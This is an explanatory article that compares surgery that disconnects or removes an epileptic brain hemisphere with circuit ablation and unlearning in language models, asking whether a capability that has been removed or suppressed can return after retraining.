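# Do ablated circuits in AI models stay disabled under retraining? A comparison with disconnecting or removing a diseased brain hemisphere

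## Brain hemispheres, neural networks and the question they share

Hemispheric surgery treats severe epilepsy that arises in one half of the brain. In an anatomical hemispherectomy, the surgeon removes the diseased half. In a hemispherotomy, the surgeon cuts its connections but leaves most of the tissue in the skull, with its blood supply. A functional hemispherectomy combines the two approaches, removing part of the hemisphere and disconnecting the rest. Circuit ablation disables part of an artificial neural network, the kind of program behind current AI models. Researchers identify the components that together carry out some computation and switch them off by overwriting their activity or setting their weights to zero.

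Both interventions can work at first and fail later. Seizures may return if a nerve pathway that the surgeon meant to cut survives. A language model may regain a capability after a little further training, or show it again under a different prompt.

### The hemispheres and how seizures spread

Each hemisphere of the brain has an outer sheet of nerve cells, the cortex. Beneath it is white matter, made up of bundles of nerve fibres. Some of these bundles, the commissures, connect the two hemispheres. The corpus callosum is by far the largest, with about 200 to 300 million fibres. Smaller commissures lie deeper, including the anterior commissure and the hippocampal commissure. The hippocampal commissure joins the two hippocampi, structures in the temporal lobes that are essential for forming memories. Other bundles, the projection fibres, run down from the cortex to the thalamus, basal ganglia,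 brainstem and spinal cord.

A seizure is a passing episode of excessive or abnormally synchronous firing among nerve cells, with effects that range from a lapse of attention to violent convulsions. Epilepsy is the tendency to have seizures repeatedly and without an immediate trigger. WHO's *Epilepsy* (2024) estimates that it affects around 50 million people. Where a seizure starts matters a good deal for surgery. The International League Against Epilepsy, the field's professional body, calls a seizure focal if it originates in networks limited to one hemisphere. The League's current position paper, *Updated classification of epileptic seizures* (Beniczky, Trinka and colleagues, 2025), adds that each type of focal seizure has a consistent starting point and preferred routes of spread, which may lead into the opposite hemisphere. When the activity involves both hemispheres, the patient can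 lose consciousness and convulse.

Rossi, Wykes and colleagues (2017), in *Focal cortical seizures start as standing waves and propagate respecting homotopic connectivity*, traced the routes that seizures take in awake mice. They chemically blocked inhibition in a small patch of the primary visual cortex and filmed the surrounding cortex through a thinned piece of skull. Brief discharges (median length half a second) stayed local. Seizures (median length 8.6 seconds) began the same way, with activity rising in the patch and, more weakly, at the spot in a neighbouring visual area that handles the same part of the visual field. After a few hundred milliseconds, the seizures spread both into adjoining tissue and along the long-range connections that ordinary vision uses. Those that lasted more than 30 seconds spread to most or all of the hemisphere in view. These were drug-induced seizures in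 mice, and the team filmed only one hemisphere, so the experiment doesn't show how seizures cross to the other. It does support the idea behind disconnection surgery, that seizures travel along normal wiring and cutting the wiring should contain them.

The corpus callosum is the obvious candidate for the route by which seizures cross between hemispheres. Surgeons sometimes cut it alone, in an operation called callosotomy, and *Functional Connectivity of the Corpus Callosum in Epilepsy Patients* says the aim is to make spread to both sides rarer and milder. The deeper commissures offer other routes. *Mirror-Image Equivalence and Interhemispheric Mirror-Image Reversal* reviews rat experiments in which seizures induced in one hippocampus led to a second focus in the opposite one, apparently through lasting changes in the synapses. The rat's hippocampal commissure differs from the human one,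 so the result applies only loosely to people. But it raises the possibility that cutting any connection between the hemispheres will not contain the seizures if a second focus has already formed on the other side.

Cutting the commissures alone also leaves the projection fibres intact. *Functional hemispheric disconnection procedures for chronic epilepsy* (Schijns, Delev and colleagues, 2024), a consensus statement by European surgeons, holds that the surgeon must interrupt both kinds of fibre on the diseased side to free the patient from seizures.

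### Epilepsy confined to one hemisphere

Doctors treat epilepsy with medicines first, and WHO estimates that up to 70 percent of people with epilepsy could live free of seizures with the right ones. Roughly 30 percent have drug-resistant epilepsy. *Automated seizure onset zone locator from resting-state functional MRI in drug-resistant epilepsy* quotes the standard definition of this as the failure of two suitable, tolerated drug regimens to keep the patient free of seizures for at least 12 months. Hemispheric surgery is for the few patients in this group whose seizures come mostly or entirely from one widely damaged hemisphere while the other appears healthy. Many of them are children who already have weakness on one side of the body and have lost half of their field of vision, so they have less function to lose from the operation.

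Four conditions account for most of these cases, and Schijns and colleagues describe each of them:

- Malformations of the cortex date from before birth. The most dramatic is hemimegalencephaly, an overgrowth of one hemisphere or some of its lobes, in which seizures typically begin soon after birth and resist drugs early.
- A stroke or bleed around the time of birth can leave a hemisphere full of cysts. The healthy side may by then have taken over some of the lost functions.
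- Rasmussen encephalitis is a rare inflammation, at about 2.4 cases per million people, that usually shrinks one hemisphere progressively. Immune treatment may slow the disease, but it does little for the seizures.
- Sturge-Weber syndrome involves abnormal blood vessels over the surface of the brain, often with a port-wine stain on the face. About 60 percent of patients become drug-resistant.

The mix of causes varies between hospitals. Among the 32 patients in *Two-year outcomes following modified transsylvian peri-insular hemispherotomy*, stroke around birth accounted for 28 percent, malformation for 25 percent, Rasmussen encephalitis for 22 percent and Sturge-Weber syndrome for 13 percent. In *‘To improve is to change’—but is it safe?*, which covers 36 operations by one surgeon, strokes and the cysts they leave accounted for two thirds.

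Surgeons report results on the Engel scale, which the neurologist Jerome Engel Jr. devised in 1987. Patients in class I no longer have disabling seizures, and those in class II have only rare ones. Class III means a worthwhile improvement, and class IV means anything less. One weakness of the scale is how much class I covers. The full table in *Health-related quality of life after epilepsy surgery* divides it into four, and only I-A means no seizures at all since the operation. I-B allows minor seizures that do not disable, I-C allows disabling seizures if none occurred in the last two years, and I-D covers patients who convulse only when they come off their drugs. *Clinical Outcome of Epilepsy Surgery of The Temporal Lobe in Paediatric Group* points out another weakness, which is that the scale puts no number on "rare". Some teams set their own thresholds. In *Characteristics of electroencephalographic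 changes after hemispheric disconnection surgery*, Cui, Gao and colleagues (2026) define class II as one or two seizures a year and class III as a reduction of at least 75 percent.

### The parts of a language model

A neural network consists of many numbers, called weights, and fixed rules for combining them with an input. A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each with two kinds of component.

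Attention heads move information between tokens. Each head computes a "query" for the current token and a "key" for each token it can look back to, compares them, and then copies over a "value" from the tokens whose keys match best. MLP neurons (the letters stand for multilayer perceptron) work on one token at a time. Each neuron becomes active when it meets a certain pattern and then adds something of its own. Heads and neurons both read from a running list of numbers, the residual stream, and add their results back into it:

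x ← x + attention(x), then x ← x + MLP(x)

Each component of a transformer adds its output to a shared stream, so information can bypass any one of them. A transformer has no equivalent of the corpus callosum, the single bundle of nerve fibers that carries most of the signals between the brain's two hemispheres.

Training adjusts a model's weights to lower its loss. For each token in the training text, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so it is close to zero when that probability is close to one and grows as the probability falls. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss. An average loss of 2.3 gives a perplexity of about 10, which is equivalent to choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Gradient descent computes how the loss would change with a small change in each weight, moves every weight a small step in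 the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times.

Fine-tuning continues training a model that already works, using a smaller and more specific set of examples. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources. It leaves the original weight matrix W frozen and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it, so the model uses W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or less than 1 percent.

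### A circuit small enough to describe

A circuit is a set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation. In most models, circuits are large and hard to understand. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, made them easier to find by training transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to stay at zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, including one where the model has to close a piece of quoted text with the same mark that opened it, single or double.

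The circuit for this task works in two steps. In the earliest MLP layer, one neuron activates on any opening quotation mark, and another takes a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one. Several layers later, an attention head uses the first neuron's output as its key, so the last token attends to the opening mark. The head uses the second neuron's output as its value and copies its sign forward, which determines which mark the model predicts.

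To isolate such circuits, the team froze as many units as they could at their average activity while holding the task loss to 0.15, or a probability of roughly 86 percent on the right answer. When they instead froze only the circuit's units and left the rest of the network intact, performance on the tasks fell severely. This is good evidence that the current network relies on these circuits for the tasks, but a separate experiment would be needed to test whether further training would rebuild them.

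Even in this tidy circuit, the four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and closing quotations uses only nine of them, so deleting the components could disturb other computations. Circuits are harder still to isolate in ordinary dense models, where nearly all weights are in use. Gao and colleagues needed circuits about 16 times as large to do the same tasks in dense models of comparable pretraining loss, and they think sparse models are unlikely ever to reach the capabilities of the best dense ones. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) notes that a single weight can also take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. The target is therefore harder to identify than in hemisphere surgery, where the surgeon knows which hemisphere to operate on.

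Developers who want to remove a capability often do without a circuit and work from examples. The forget set holds examples of what the model should lose, say passages on making a pathogen more transmissible, and the retain set holds examples of what it should keep, such as general biology and ordinary prose. Unlearning is the umbrella term for procedures that aim to take out the one and spare the other. A simple recipe minimises

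loss on the retain set − λ × loss on the forget set

where λ sets how hard to push. A high loss on the forget set then has the same limitation as a good Engel class: it measures behaviour, and the weights may hold more than the behaviour shows.

### Gone, or only cut off

In both fields, the question is whether an intervention that stops an unwanted activity has removed its source or only disconnected it, and what could bring the activity back.

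The first half of the question has a clear answer for hemispherotomy, because the surgeon deliberately leaves the source in place. Cui and colleagues recorded the brain's electrical activity (EEG) in 16 children. Three to four months after surgery, epileptic discharges in the disconnected hemisphere had increased in 11 of them, yet all 16 were free of seizures at two years. In *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025) studied ten children and found slow waves typical of deep sleep in the disconnected cortex while the children were awake, in some cases years after the operation.

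The second half of the question is harder. One child in the group that Cui and colleagues followed had seizures again after a year. A scan showed surviving fibres, and a repeat disconnection stopped the seizures. Natteru, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Seizure recurrence after hemispheric disconnection*, describe a girl whose seizures returned four months after a functional hemispherectomy. The scan showed no surviving connection, and on EEG the seizures appeared to come from her healthy hemisphere. Her surgeons removed the disconnected hemisphere anyway, and five years after surgery she was still free of seizures. The physicians infer that a connection had survived undetected. This is a single case and the inference rests on the outcome, but the result is hard to explain if the seizures had started in the healthy hemisphere.

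In a neural network, even the first half of the question is open. When a capability no longer shows, the intervention may have removed it from the weights or only suppressed it. Researchers can read every weight and copy the model freely, but they mostly cannot tell by inspection what the weights encode. So they try to bring the capability back with new prompts or fine-tuning. If it returns after fine-tuning, it may not have been there all along, because a network can also learn a capability from scratch. Researchers therefore need to compare the result with that of a model that never had the capability and was given the same fine-tuning.

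The answer matters in practice to AI developers. A model trained on a large share of the internet learns dangerous information, such as how to make weapons or break into computer systems. Developers usually train the model to refuse requests for it, which can leave the knowledge intact. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone with modest hardware can fine-tune them with LoRA, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Keeping the weights private helps only partly, since many companies let customers fine-tune their models and all of them continue to train their own. Developers would like to delete a dangerous capability and know that later training will not restore it. If they can only suppress it, they need to know how much training would bring it back.

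## Disconnecting a hemisphere and removing it

Surgeons removed whole hemispheres for decades before they learned to disconnect them. Walter Dandy reported the first human cases in 1928, in five patients with malignant brain tumours. Two died within two weeks, but one lived another three and a half years, which showed that a person can survive with a single hemisphere. *Peri-Insular Hemispherotomy* (Yates, Malone and colleagues, 2023) dates the first use against epilepsy to an operation by McKenzie in 1938. Krynauw published the first series of epilepsy patients in South Africa in 1950. Schijns and colleagues report that he operated on 12 people, ten of whom had seizures, and that their behaviour improved more than he had expected.

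### Removing the hemisphere

In an anatomical hemispherectomy, the surgeon opens most of one side of the skull and clips the main arteries to the hemisphere, sparing the small deep branches. The surgeon then cuts the corpus callosum, isolates the basal ganglia and removes the lobes around them, often the frontal and temporal lobes first and the parietal and occipital lobes last. The surgeon usually removes the insula too, a patch of cortex hidden in the Sylvian fissure, the deep fold between the temporal lobe and the lobes above it. Even this operation leaves the basal ganglia and thalamus on the diseased side in place.

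Removing the hemisphere worked well against seizures. *Modified Vertical Parasagittal Sub-Insular Hemispherotomy* (Del Gaudio, Ferrao Santos and Raftopoulos, 2023) cites a rate of 85 percent for complete or nearly complete freedom from seizures, but it also reports that about 35 percent of patients deteriorated neurologically in the long run. Autopsies revealed patches of dead tissue just below the brain's surface and inflamed membranes around the brain, laden with hemosiderin, an iron-rich pigment left by old bleeding. Doctors call this condition superficial cerebral hemosiderosis.

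Removing a hemisphere can lead to hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid that can press on the brain and often requires a shunt, a permanent drainage tube. The usual explanation is repeated slight bleeding. Removal leaves a large cavity with a raw inner surface, which in the early operations was open to the cerebrospinal fluid, the liquid that surrounds the brain and fills its inner chambers, the ventricles. The remaining hemisphere could shift towards the cavity and tear small blood vessels. The blood would then irritate the surrounding surfaces and hinder the reabsorption of fluid. Theodore Rasmussen's 1982 review of the Montreal patients described hydrocephalus that in some cases appeared ten years or more after surgery.

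Some surgeons continued to remove tissue but tried to reduce the problems caused by the cavity. In hemidecortication, they strip off the cortex but leave the white matter around the ventricle, which exposes less of the ventricle. *Modified hemispherectomy for infantile hemiparesis and epilepsy* describes another remedy, which Adams proposed in 1983. He used a piece of muscle to plug the opening between the ventricle on the operated side and the rest of the fluid system, then stitched the brain's outer membrane inwards to shrink the cavity.

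Researchers still dispute whether hemosiderosis caused the late decline. *Intact intracranial breast prosthesis*, a report with 28 years of scans after treatment for late complications of hemispherectomy, attributes the decline to hydrocephalus that doctors could easily miss before CT scanning. It adds that nobody has reported superficial hemosiderosis for four decades. Schijns and colleagues also find no cases in recent series, but they think this is probably because surgeons now destroy less tissue and spill less blood. Surgeons also performed far fewer removals over those decades, so the lack of new cases is not enough to establish which explanation is right.

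### Leaving the tissue in place

Rasmussen responded differently to the late complications. In the functional hemispherectomy, which he first performed in 1974, he removed the central part of the hemisphere and the temporal lobe, cut the corpus callosum, and disconnected the frontal and occipital ends but left them in place. The remaining tissue filled much of the space. He called the result "functionally complete but anatomically subtotal", and it controlled his patients' seizures about as well as full removal did.

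In the 1990s, surgeons reduced the removal further and turned the operation into a hemispherotomy. To isolate a hemisphere this way, they have to interrupt several sets of fibres:

- the projection fibres, which run down from the cortex
- the corpus callosum, along its whole length
- the fornix, the main outgoing bundle of the hippocampus, together with the hippocampal commissure
- the fibres under the frontal lobe, and those that join the inner temporal lobe, including the amygdala, to its surroundings
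- the anterior commissure

Surgeons can make most of these cuts from the lateral ventricle, a C-shaped chamber that curves from the frontal lobe backwards and round into the temporal lobe. They therefore work through it, and the techniques differ mainly in how they enter it.

In the lateral techniques, the surgeon goes in from the side. In the peri-insular hemispherotomy, which Villemure and Mascott described in 1995, the surgeon removes the strips of cortex just above and below the insula and continues inwards to the ventricle, cutting the projection fibres. From inside the ventricle, the surgeon cuts the corpus callosum, the connections of the hippocampus and the fibres under the frontal lobe. The surgeon also removes the front of the hippocampus and part of the amygdala, and finally suctions out the insula. In Schramm's transsylvian version, the surgeon opens the Sylvian fissure instead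 of removing the cortex on either side of it. This version needs a skull opening of only about 4 by 4 to 5 by 6 centimetres and spares the major arteries. It suits a shrunken hemisphere, such as one damaged by a stroke before birth, but is a poor choice for an overgrown one.

In Delalande's vertical technique, from 1992, the surgeon enters the brain from above, near the midline. The surgeon removes a block of frontal cortex about 5 centimetres long and 3 wide to reach the ventricle, and cuts the corpus callosum from there. After dividing the fornix at the back, the surgeon cuts down along the outer side of the thalamus to the part of the ventricle inside the temporal lobe. The surgeon then removes the amygdala and a small piece of cortex on the underside of the frontal lobe, and joins the remaining cuts. The insula stays in place on the disconnected side. Del Gaudio and colleagues use a variant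 in which they remove a block of at most 2 by 1 centimetres to reach the ventricle.

Even a complete hemispherotomy may leave the disconnected cortex with one input. Colombo and colleagues point out that in some patients, fibres from the olfactory bulb still carry smell signals to it.

Disconnection is now the standard approach in Europe. Schijns and colleagues surveyed 27 centres and found that 13 used only lateral techniques, 8 only vertical ones and 6 both. The choice depended strongly on where the surgeon had trained. A few centres still remove whole hemispheres, mostly when seizures have come back or when the hemisphere is overgrown and its anatomy badly distorted.

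### Deaths, blood loss and hydrocephalus

Older publications put mortality from anatomical hemispherectomy at between 2 and 10 percent, according to Schijns and colleagues. Patients lost large amounts of blood, mainly through tears in the large vein along the top of the brain, and the loss of surface veins could make the brain swell after surgery. In one large series of children who had a hemispherotomy, 1 percent died, and several recent series report no deaths.

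The largest comparison, *Disconnective Approach Leads to Superior Seizure Outcome Compared to Other Hemispheric Procedures* (Puhahn-Schmeiser, Höller and colleagues, 2025), draws on 555 articles going back to the 1950s. Its three groups are removal (anatomical hemispherectomy and hemidecortication), disconnection (vertical and transsylvian hemispherotomies) and combined surgery (Rasmussen's functional hemispherectomy and the peri-insular operation). Among patients with individual records and at least a year of follow-up, 7.1 percent died after removal, 1.2 percent after disconnection and 0.6 percent after combined surgery.

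These figures exaggerate the danger of removal, because the removals were on average done much longer ago. Once the team adjusted for the year of the study, the difference in deaths between removal and disconnection was no longer significant, although removal still did worse than combined surgery. The team also assumed that nobody had died in any study that didn't mention deaths, so all the rates may be too low.

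Blood loss has fallen along with the amount of tissue that surgeons remove. Schijns and colleagues cite an older series in which every patient needed a transfusion. Del Gaudio and colleagues transfused about a fifth of their patients, with an average of 123 millilitres. These patients were significantly younger than the rest, and a small child has little blood to lose, whatever the technique. In a multinational study of epilepsy surgery before the age of three months, all the infants who had hemispheric operations received transfusions.

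Hydrocephalus remains the most common serious complication. *Comparison of Hemispheric Surgery Techniques for Pediatric Drug-Resistant Epilepsy* (Chen, Harris and colleagues, 2023) collected individual records for 686 children from 55 studies. Among children whose records covered hydrocephalus, 45 percent developed it after anatomical hemispherectomy, compared with 12 percent after the operations that leave tissue in place.

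The children who had a removal were much younger, however, with a median age of 1.3 years against 5.0, and 43 percent of them had hemimegalencephaly against 14 percent. That condition seems to raise the risk of hydrocephalus by itself. Del Gaudio and colleagues report that in Delalande's own series of vertical hemispherotomies, 16 percent of all patients needed a shunt, but 77 percent of those with hemimegalencephaly did. Other sources give a smaller difference between the techniques. *What are hemispheric surgeries?*, a guide from the patient organisation The Brain Recovery Project, puts the risk at 30 percent after anatomical and 20 percent after functional hemispherectomy, and Puhahn-Schmeiser and colleagues found no significant difference. Removal probably does make hydrocephalus more likely, though by less than Chen's raw figures suggest.

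The route of disconnection seems to matter little for this complication. *Lateral versus vertical hemispheric disconnection for epilepsy* (2022), another meta-analysis, found that about 11 percent of patients needed a shunt after either approach. Yates and colleagues pooled 393 peri-insular operations and found a rate of 8.6 percent.

Disconnection does not protect the functions that the diseased hemisphere still performs, because the cut stops useful signals as well as seizures. After a complete disconnection, as after removal, patients lose half of their field of vision if the disease has not already taken it. In the series that Schijns and colleagues cite, between 8 and 21 percent of patients were left with new or worse weakness on one side of the body. Keeping the tissue makes the operation safer and leaves a smaller cavity.

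### Seizure freedom after removal and after disconnection

If the diseased tissue were dangerous merely by being there, patients should do best after removal and worst after disconnection. The pooled figures from Puhahn-Schmeiser and colleagues show nothing of the kind:

| Outcome | Removal | Combined | Disconnection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure-free, pooled by study (4,445 patients) | 67% | 70% | 80% |
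| Seizure-free, individual records, at least one year of follow-up (1,165 patients) | 70% | 64% | 83% |

The gap in seizure freedom more likely comes from differences between the patients who had each operation than from the operations themselves, although the team concludes that disconnection is clearly superior. Cortex that a surgeon has taken out can't produce seizures. Patients who still have seizures after a removal must have them from tissue that stayed behind or from the other hemisphere, and a hemispherotomy has no obvious advantage against either. None of the studies assigned patients to an operation at random, and only 24 of them compared techniques. The year of publication did not explain the gap, but the team could not adjust for the cause of the epilepsy because older articles don't report it by current standards.

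The chance of becoming seizure-free depends heavily on the cause of the epilepsy. Schijns and colleagues give rates of seizure freedom above 90 percent after a stroke around birth and of at least 60 percent for hemimegalencephaly. Yates and colleagues found a similar difference among patients treated with the same technique. In studies where most patients had developmental conditions, 69 percent reached Engel class I, compared with 84 percent in the other studies. A hospital that reserves removal for overgrown hemispheres will therefore get worse results from removal than from disconnection, even if the two operations are equally good. The few patients who still have removals also include some whose seizures returned after an earlier operation, and these are difficult cases too.

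The groupings are also somewhat confusing, because Puhahn-Schmeiser and colleagues count the peri-insular operation as combined surgery, while most surgeons class it as a hemispherotomy. In the review by Yates and colleagues, 82 percent of patients who had this operation reached class I, close to the table's figure for disconnection and well above its figure for combined surgery.

Chen and colleagues found no clear difference in seizure freedom between removing a hemisphere and disconnecting it. Of the 61 children who had an anatomical hemispherectomy, which removes the hemisphere, 79 percent were seizure-free when last seen, against 71 percent of the 625 who had a functional hemispherectomy or a hemispherotomy. With so few removals, chance could easily produce a gap of that size (p = 0.26). The team then matched children on predictors of outcome, such as the age at which seizures began and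 whether a stroke had caused them, and compared how soon seizures returned. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of recurrence in the two groups, had a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.88 to 9.56, a range that includes both no difference and a very large one.

Follow-up was uneven as well, at a median of 9.6 years after removal and 3.5 years after the other operations, and results get worse with time. NeurologyLive's *Hemispherectomy similarly safe and effective in adults and children with epilepsy* gives rates for children at the Cleveland Clinic of 78 percent seizure-free at six months, 71 percent at two years and 63 percent at five years and beyond. The children with removals had more time to relapse and still did at least as well. But a count at the last visit leaves out failures that a second operation corrected. About 10 percent of the children in the functional group had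 further hemispheric surgery, compared with none after removal.

Studies also disagree about whether vertical or lateral hemispherotomy works better. In the records that Chen and colleagues collected, 81 percent of children were seizure-free after vertical operations and 71 percent after lateral ones, and vertical operations still had an advantage after matching. The 2022 meta-analysis found similar results for both. *Hemispherotomy Technique Does Not Determine Seizure Outcome in Pediatric Drug-Resistant Epilepsy* (Ramantani, Bulteau and colleagues, 2022) also argues that the choice makes no difference.

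This evidence does not show that leaving the tissue in the skull reduces seizure control, though nobody has run a trial that could rule out a modest reduction. *Determinants of Functional Outcome after Pediatric Hemispherotomy* reports that 75 percent of 455 children were seizure-free after hemispherotomy, the disconnection procedure, at five centres between 2000 and 2016.

The best results come from a single surgeon. In *Two-year outcomes following modified transsylvian peri-insular hemispherotomy*, all 32 patients were in Engel class I a year after surgery, 31 of them in class I-A, with no seizures at all. One moved away, and the other 31 were still in class I at two years. By then 22 patients had stopped all their epilepsy drugs. The surgeon did remove the insula and, in some cases, part of the hippocampus, and no patient had seizures that began independently in the other hemisphere. But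 most of the diseased cortex stayed in place, and if its mere presence caused seizures, success in all 32 patients would be very unlikely.

### Activity in the disconnected hemisphere

Disconnected tissue remains electrically active, and Colombo and colleagues made the most careful measurements of its background activity. They studied ten children at a hospital in Milan, where surgeons disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven and a large rear part of one in the other three. Each child had an EEG with 19 scalp electrodes up to a year before surgery and another 7 to 35 months after. The children lay awake during the recordings, and the team analysed at least three minutes without epileptic discharges from each one.

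They measured the strength of very slow waves, between 0.5 and 2 cycles per second, and how steeply the power of the signal falls as frequency rises. Power P at frequency f roughly follows

log P = a + β log f

where a is a constant. The slope β, which the team calls the spectral exponent, is negative, and a more negative value means that slow waves make up more of the signal. It falls in deep sleep and under general anaesthesia. Because it depends on the balance between slow and fast waves, it is less sensitive than raw power to how much tissue lies under the electrodes.

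After surgery, slow waves grew stronger and the slope became steeper in the disconnected cortex of all ten children. The team compared their recordings with those of 44 healthy children who were awake or napping. The disconnected hemisphere fell between the second and the third, deepest stage of sleep, while the other hemisphere stayed in the range for wakefulness. The other hemisphere had also lost its fibres from across the midline but showed no significant slowing, so the team attributes the slow waves mainly to the loss of input from the thalamus and brainstem.

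This state differs from ordinary sleep. The disconnected cortex produced no spindles, the short bursts of faster waves that the thalamus generates in sleeping people, and its slow waves were weaker and longer than those of healthy sleepers. Animal research suggests that isolated cortex produces slow waves on its own, since slabs of cortex that experimenters have cut off from their surroundings also produce them. Small slabs produce bursts of activity separated by long silences, while larger slabs produce continuous waves.

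Researchers have not settled whether an isolated hemisphere could have experiences of its own. Two earlier brain-imaging studies found that activity in networks on the disconnected side still fluctuated together, and one raised the possibility of an "island of awareness". Colombo and colleagues think their results favour absent or reduced awareness, but they are cautious because people woken from deep sleep sometimes report dreams.

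The tissue can still be epileptic despite the slow waves. The team excluded every stretch of recording with epileptic discharges, and other researchers have found many of these. Cleveland Clinic's *After Disconnective Hemispherectomy, Epileptiform Discharges Are Common on the Operated Side* (2021) reports on 50 children who were free of seizures after surgery, a larger group than Cui and colleagues followed. Forty-seven of the children had a disconnection, and 40 of the 50 had epileptic discharges in the operated hemisphere.

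Such discharges are a poor guide to whether the child is safe from further seizures. The Cleveland doctors had stopped all epilepsy drugs without seizures returning in 19 of the 34 children who had discharges only on the disconnected side, and in eight of the nine who had none on either side. With groups this small, the difference was not statistically significant. The study included only seizure-free children, so it can't show whether discharges are more common in patients whose surgery fails.

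In four of the 50 children, EEGs recorded complete seizures in the operated hemisphere rather than only scattered discharges. The diseased tissue could still produce seizures, but they no longer had a route to the rest of the brain. They did not spread to the other side, and the children showed no outward sign of them.

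## Why seizures return when connections survive

A seizure in a fully disconnected hemisphere cannot spread to the rest of the brain. Yet *Lateral versus vertical hemispheric disconnection for epilepsy* pooled 825 patients and found that only about 80 percent were free of disabling seizures (Engel class I) after a hemispherotomy, whether the surgeon used a lateral or vertical approach. When seizures persist or return, doctors usually look first for a residual connection, a pathway that survived although the surgeon meant to cut it. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2017), in *Usefulness of intraoperative insular electrocorticography in modified functional hemispherectomy*, call incomplete disconnection the most common cause of failure.

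### How a discharge leaves the hemisphere

During a seizure, many cortical cells fire almost in unison, and each sends impulses along its own fibre. The impulses stop wherever the surgeon has cut the fibre, but an intact bundle of fibres carries a synchronised volley of them into the healthy hemisphere.

Most of the fibres between the hemispheres excite the cells they reach. Healthy cortex can absorb an occasional volley of impulses because the volley also activates nearby inhibitory cells. But a seizure sends many volleys in quick succession, and their effects can add up faster than inhibition can contain them. The receiving cells then start to fire together too, and the healthy hemisphere spreads the seizure through its own connections, into neighbouring cortex and down to the brainstem and spinal cord.

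The surviving bundle only has to start this process, because the healthy hemisphere produces the rest of the seizure. This is probably why seizures can return after a large operation even when only a small connection survives.

A discharge can also spread downwards without crossing to the other hemisphere. *Second surgery after vertical paramedian hemispherotomy for epilepsy recurrence* (Baltus, El M'Kaddem and colleagues, 2023) describes two girls with Rasmussen encephalitis whose corpus callosum looked completely cut on MRI. Their attacks after surgery involved a racing heart and laboured breathing, with nausea in one girl and wide pupils in the other. The brainstem and hypothalamus control these functions, and the amygdala connects to both. In each girl, part of the amygdala remained, and a connection leading out of it appeared to have survived. The surgeon removed the remnant, and the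 girls were free of seizures when last seen, 12 and 21 months later.

One of these girls stopped having convulsions straight after the first operation, so her doctors considered her cured for 22 months and withdrew her drugs. She had bouts of vomiting in that period, which were probably seizures that nobody recognised at the time and that no longer reached the parts of the brain that move the limbs.

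Natteru and colleagues list the places where surgeons most often leave connections:

- the genu, the bend at the front of the corpus callosum, and the splenium, its thick rear end
- the frontobasal region, on the underside of the frontal lobe
- the temporal stem, a bridge of white matter between the temporal lobe and the rest of the hemisphere
- the insula

These places lie deep, and several are next to structures the surgeon wants to spare. Arteries run over the insula, and Kim and colleagues cite an average distance of only 5.7 millimetres from its lower edge to the basal ganglia. The genu is hard to reach for a similar reason. *Computer-assisted planning for minimally invasive anterior two-thirds laser corpus callosotomy* simulated a different operation, in which a laser destroys the front of the corpus callosum. One expert's plans left fibres intact in four of ten patients, and another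 expert's plans did so in two. The remaining fibres were always at the very front of the genu, because blood vessels limited the angle of approach.

Surgeons occasionally knowingly leave a connection intact. In one of the 36 operations in *‘To improve is to change’—but is it safe?*, the surgeon decided not to cut the corpus callosum at all after the thin cortex folded over and veins began to bleed.

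### Evidence that surviving fibres matter

If residual connections cause relapses, they should be more common in patients who relapse than in those who don't. Lehmann, Egger and colleagues (2019) tested this at a hospital in Freiburg in *Remaining Corpus Callosum Connections Influence Seizure Outcome After Functional Hemispherectomy*. Two reviewers examined the MRI scans of 49 patients followed for at least a year. Fibres of the corpus callosum remained in 3 of the 35 seizure-free patients (9 percent) and in 3 of the 7 whose seizures seemed to come from the operated side (43 percent). Fisher's exact test on these counts gives a p-value of about 0.05, so the difference could still be chance. But two of the seven became seizure-free after surgeons destroyed the remaining connections with heat, which supports a causal link.

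A surviving fibre bundle can also be harmless. Three Freiburg patients had callosal fibres left but no seizures. Nearly all the seizure-free patients still had their anterior and posterior commissures, two small bundles that the Freiburg technique normally leaves intact. Four of the seven patients with seizures from the operated side had only these commissures left, so the scans don't explain why these four relapsed and the seizure-free patients did not.

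A larger study, *Hemispherotomy in children* (Kalbhenn, Cloppenborg and colleagues, 2023), followed 140 children for at least two years and found a much wider gap. At two years, 79 of the 89 children with a complete disconnection were free of all seizures (89 percent), compared with 8 of the 23 whose insula was still partly connected (35 percent). Some of this gap may come from the disease itself, because a malformed hemisphere is harder to disconnect and children who have one are less likely to do well.

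*Hemispherotomy* (Kalbhenn, Polster and colleagues, 2017), an earlier report from the same hospital in Bielefeld, compared results before and after a change of technique. From 2013, the surgeons disconnected the insula as a separate step and removed more cortex from the underside and inner face of the frontal lobe. Seizure freedom rose from 55 percent of 120 patients to 83 percent of 24. The mix of causes of epilepsy had not changed significantly over the years, though other aspects of care may have improved.

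Second operations allow a more direct test. If the suspected fibres carry the seizures, cutting them should stop the seizures. Kiehna, Widjaja and colleagues looked for such fibres in *Utility of diffusion tensor imaging studies linked to neuronavigation and other modalities* (2016). They used diffusion tensor imaging (DTI), a form of MRI that measures the directions in which water moves through tissue. Water moves more easily along nerve fibres than across them, so software can reconstruct the likely course of a bundle.

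The team studied eight patients whose seizures had returned. Long video-EEG recordings indicated that the seizures came from the operated side. Six patients had first had a peri-insular hemispherotomy and two a hemidecortication. DTI showed limited but definite connections between the hemispheres in all eight, mostly at the genu and just below it. Surgeons reopened the skull and used the scans to guide them in cutting these fibres, which took three hours on average. At least two years later, five patients were seizure-free and the other three had only rare seizures (Engel class II).

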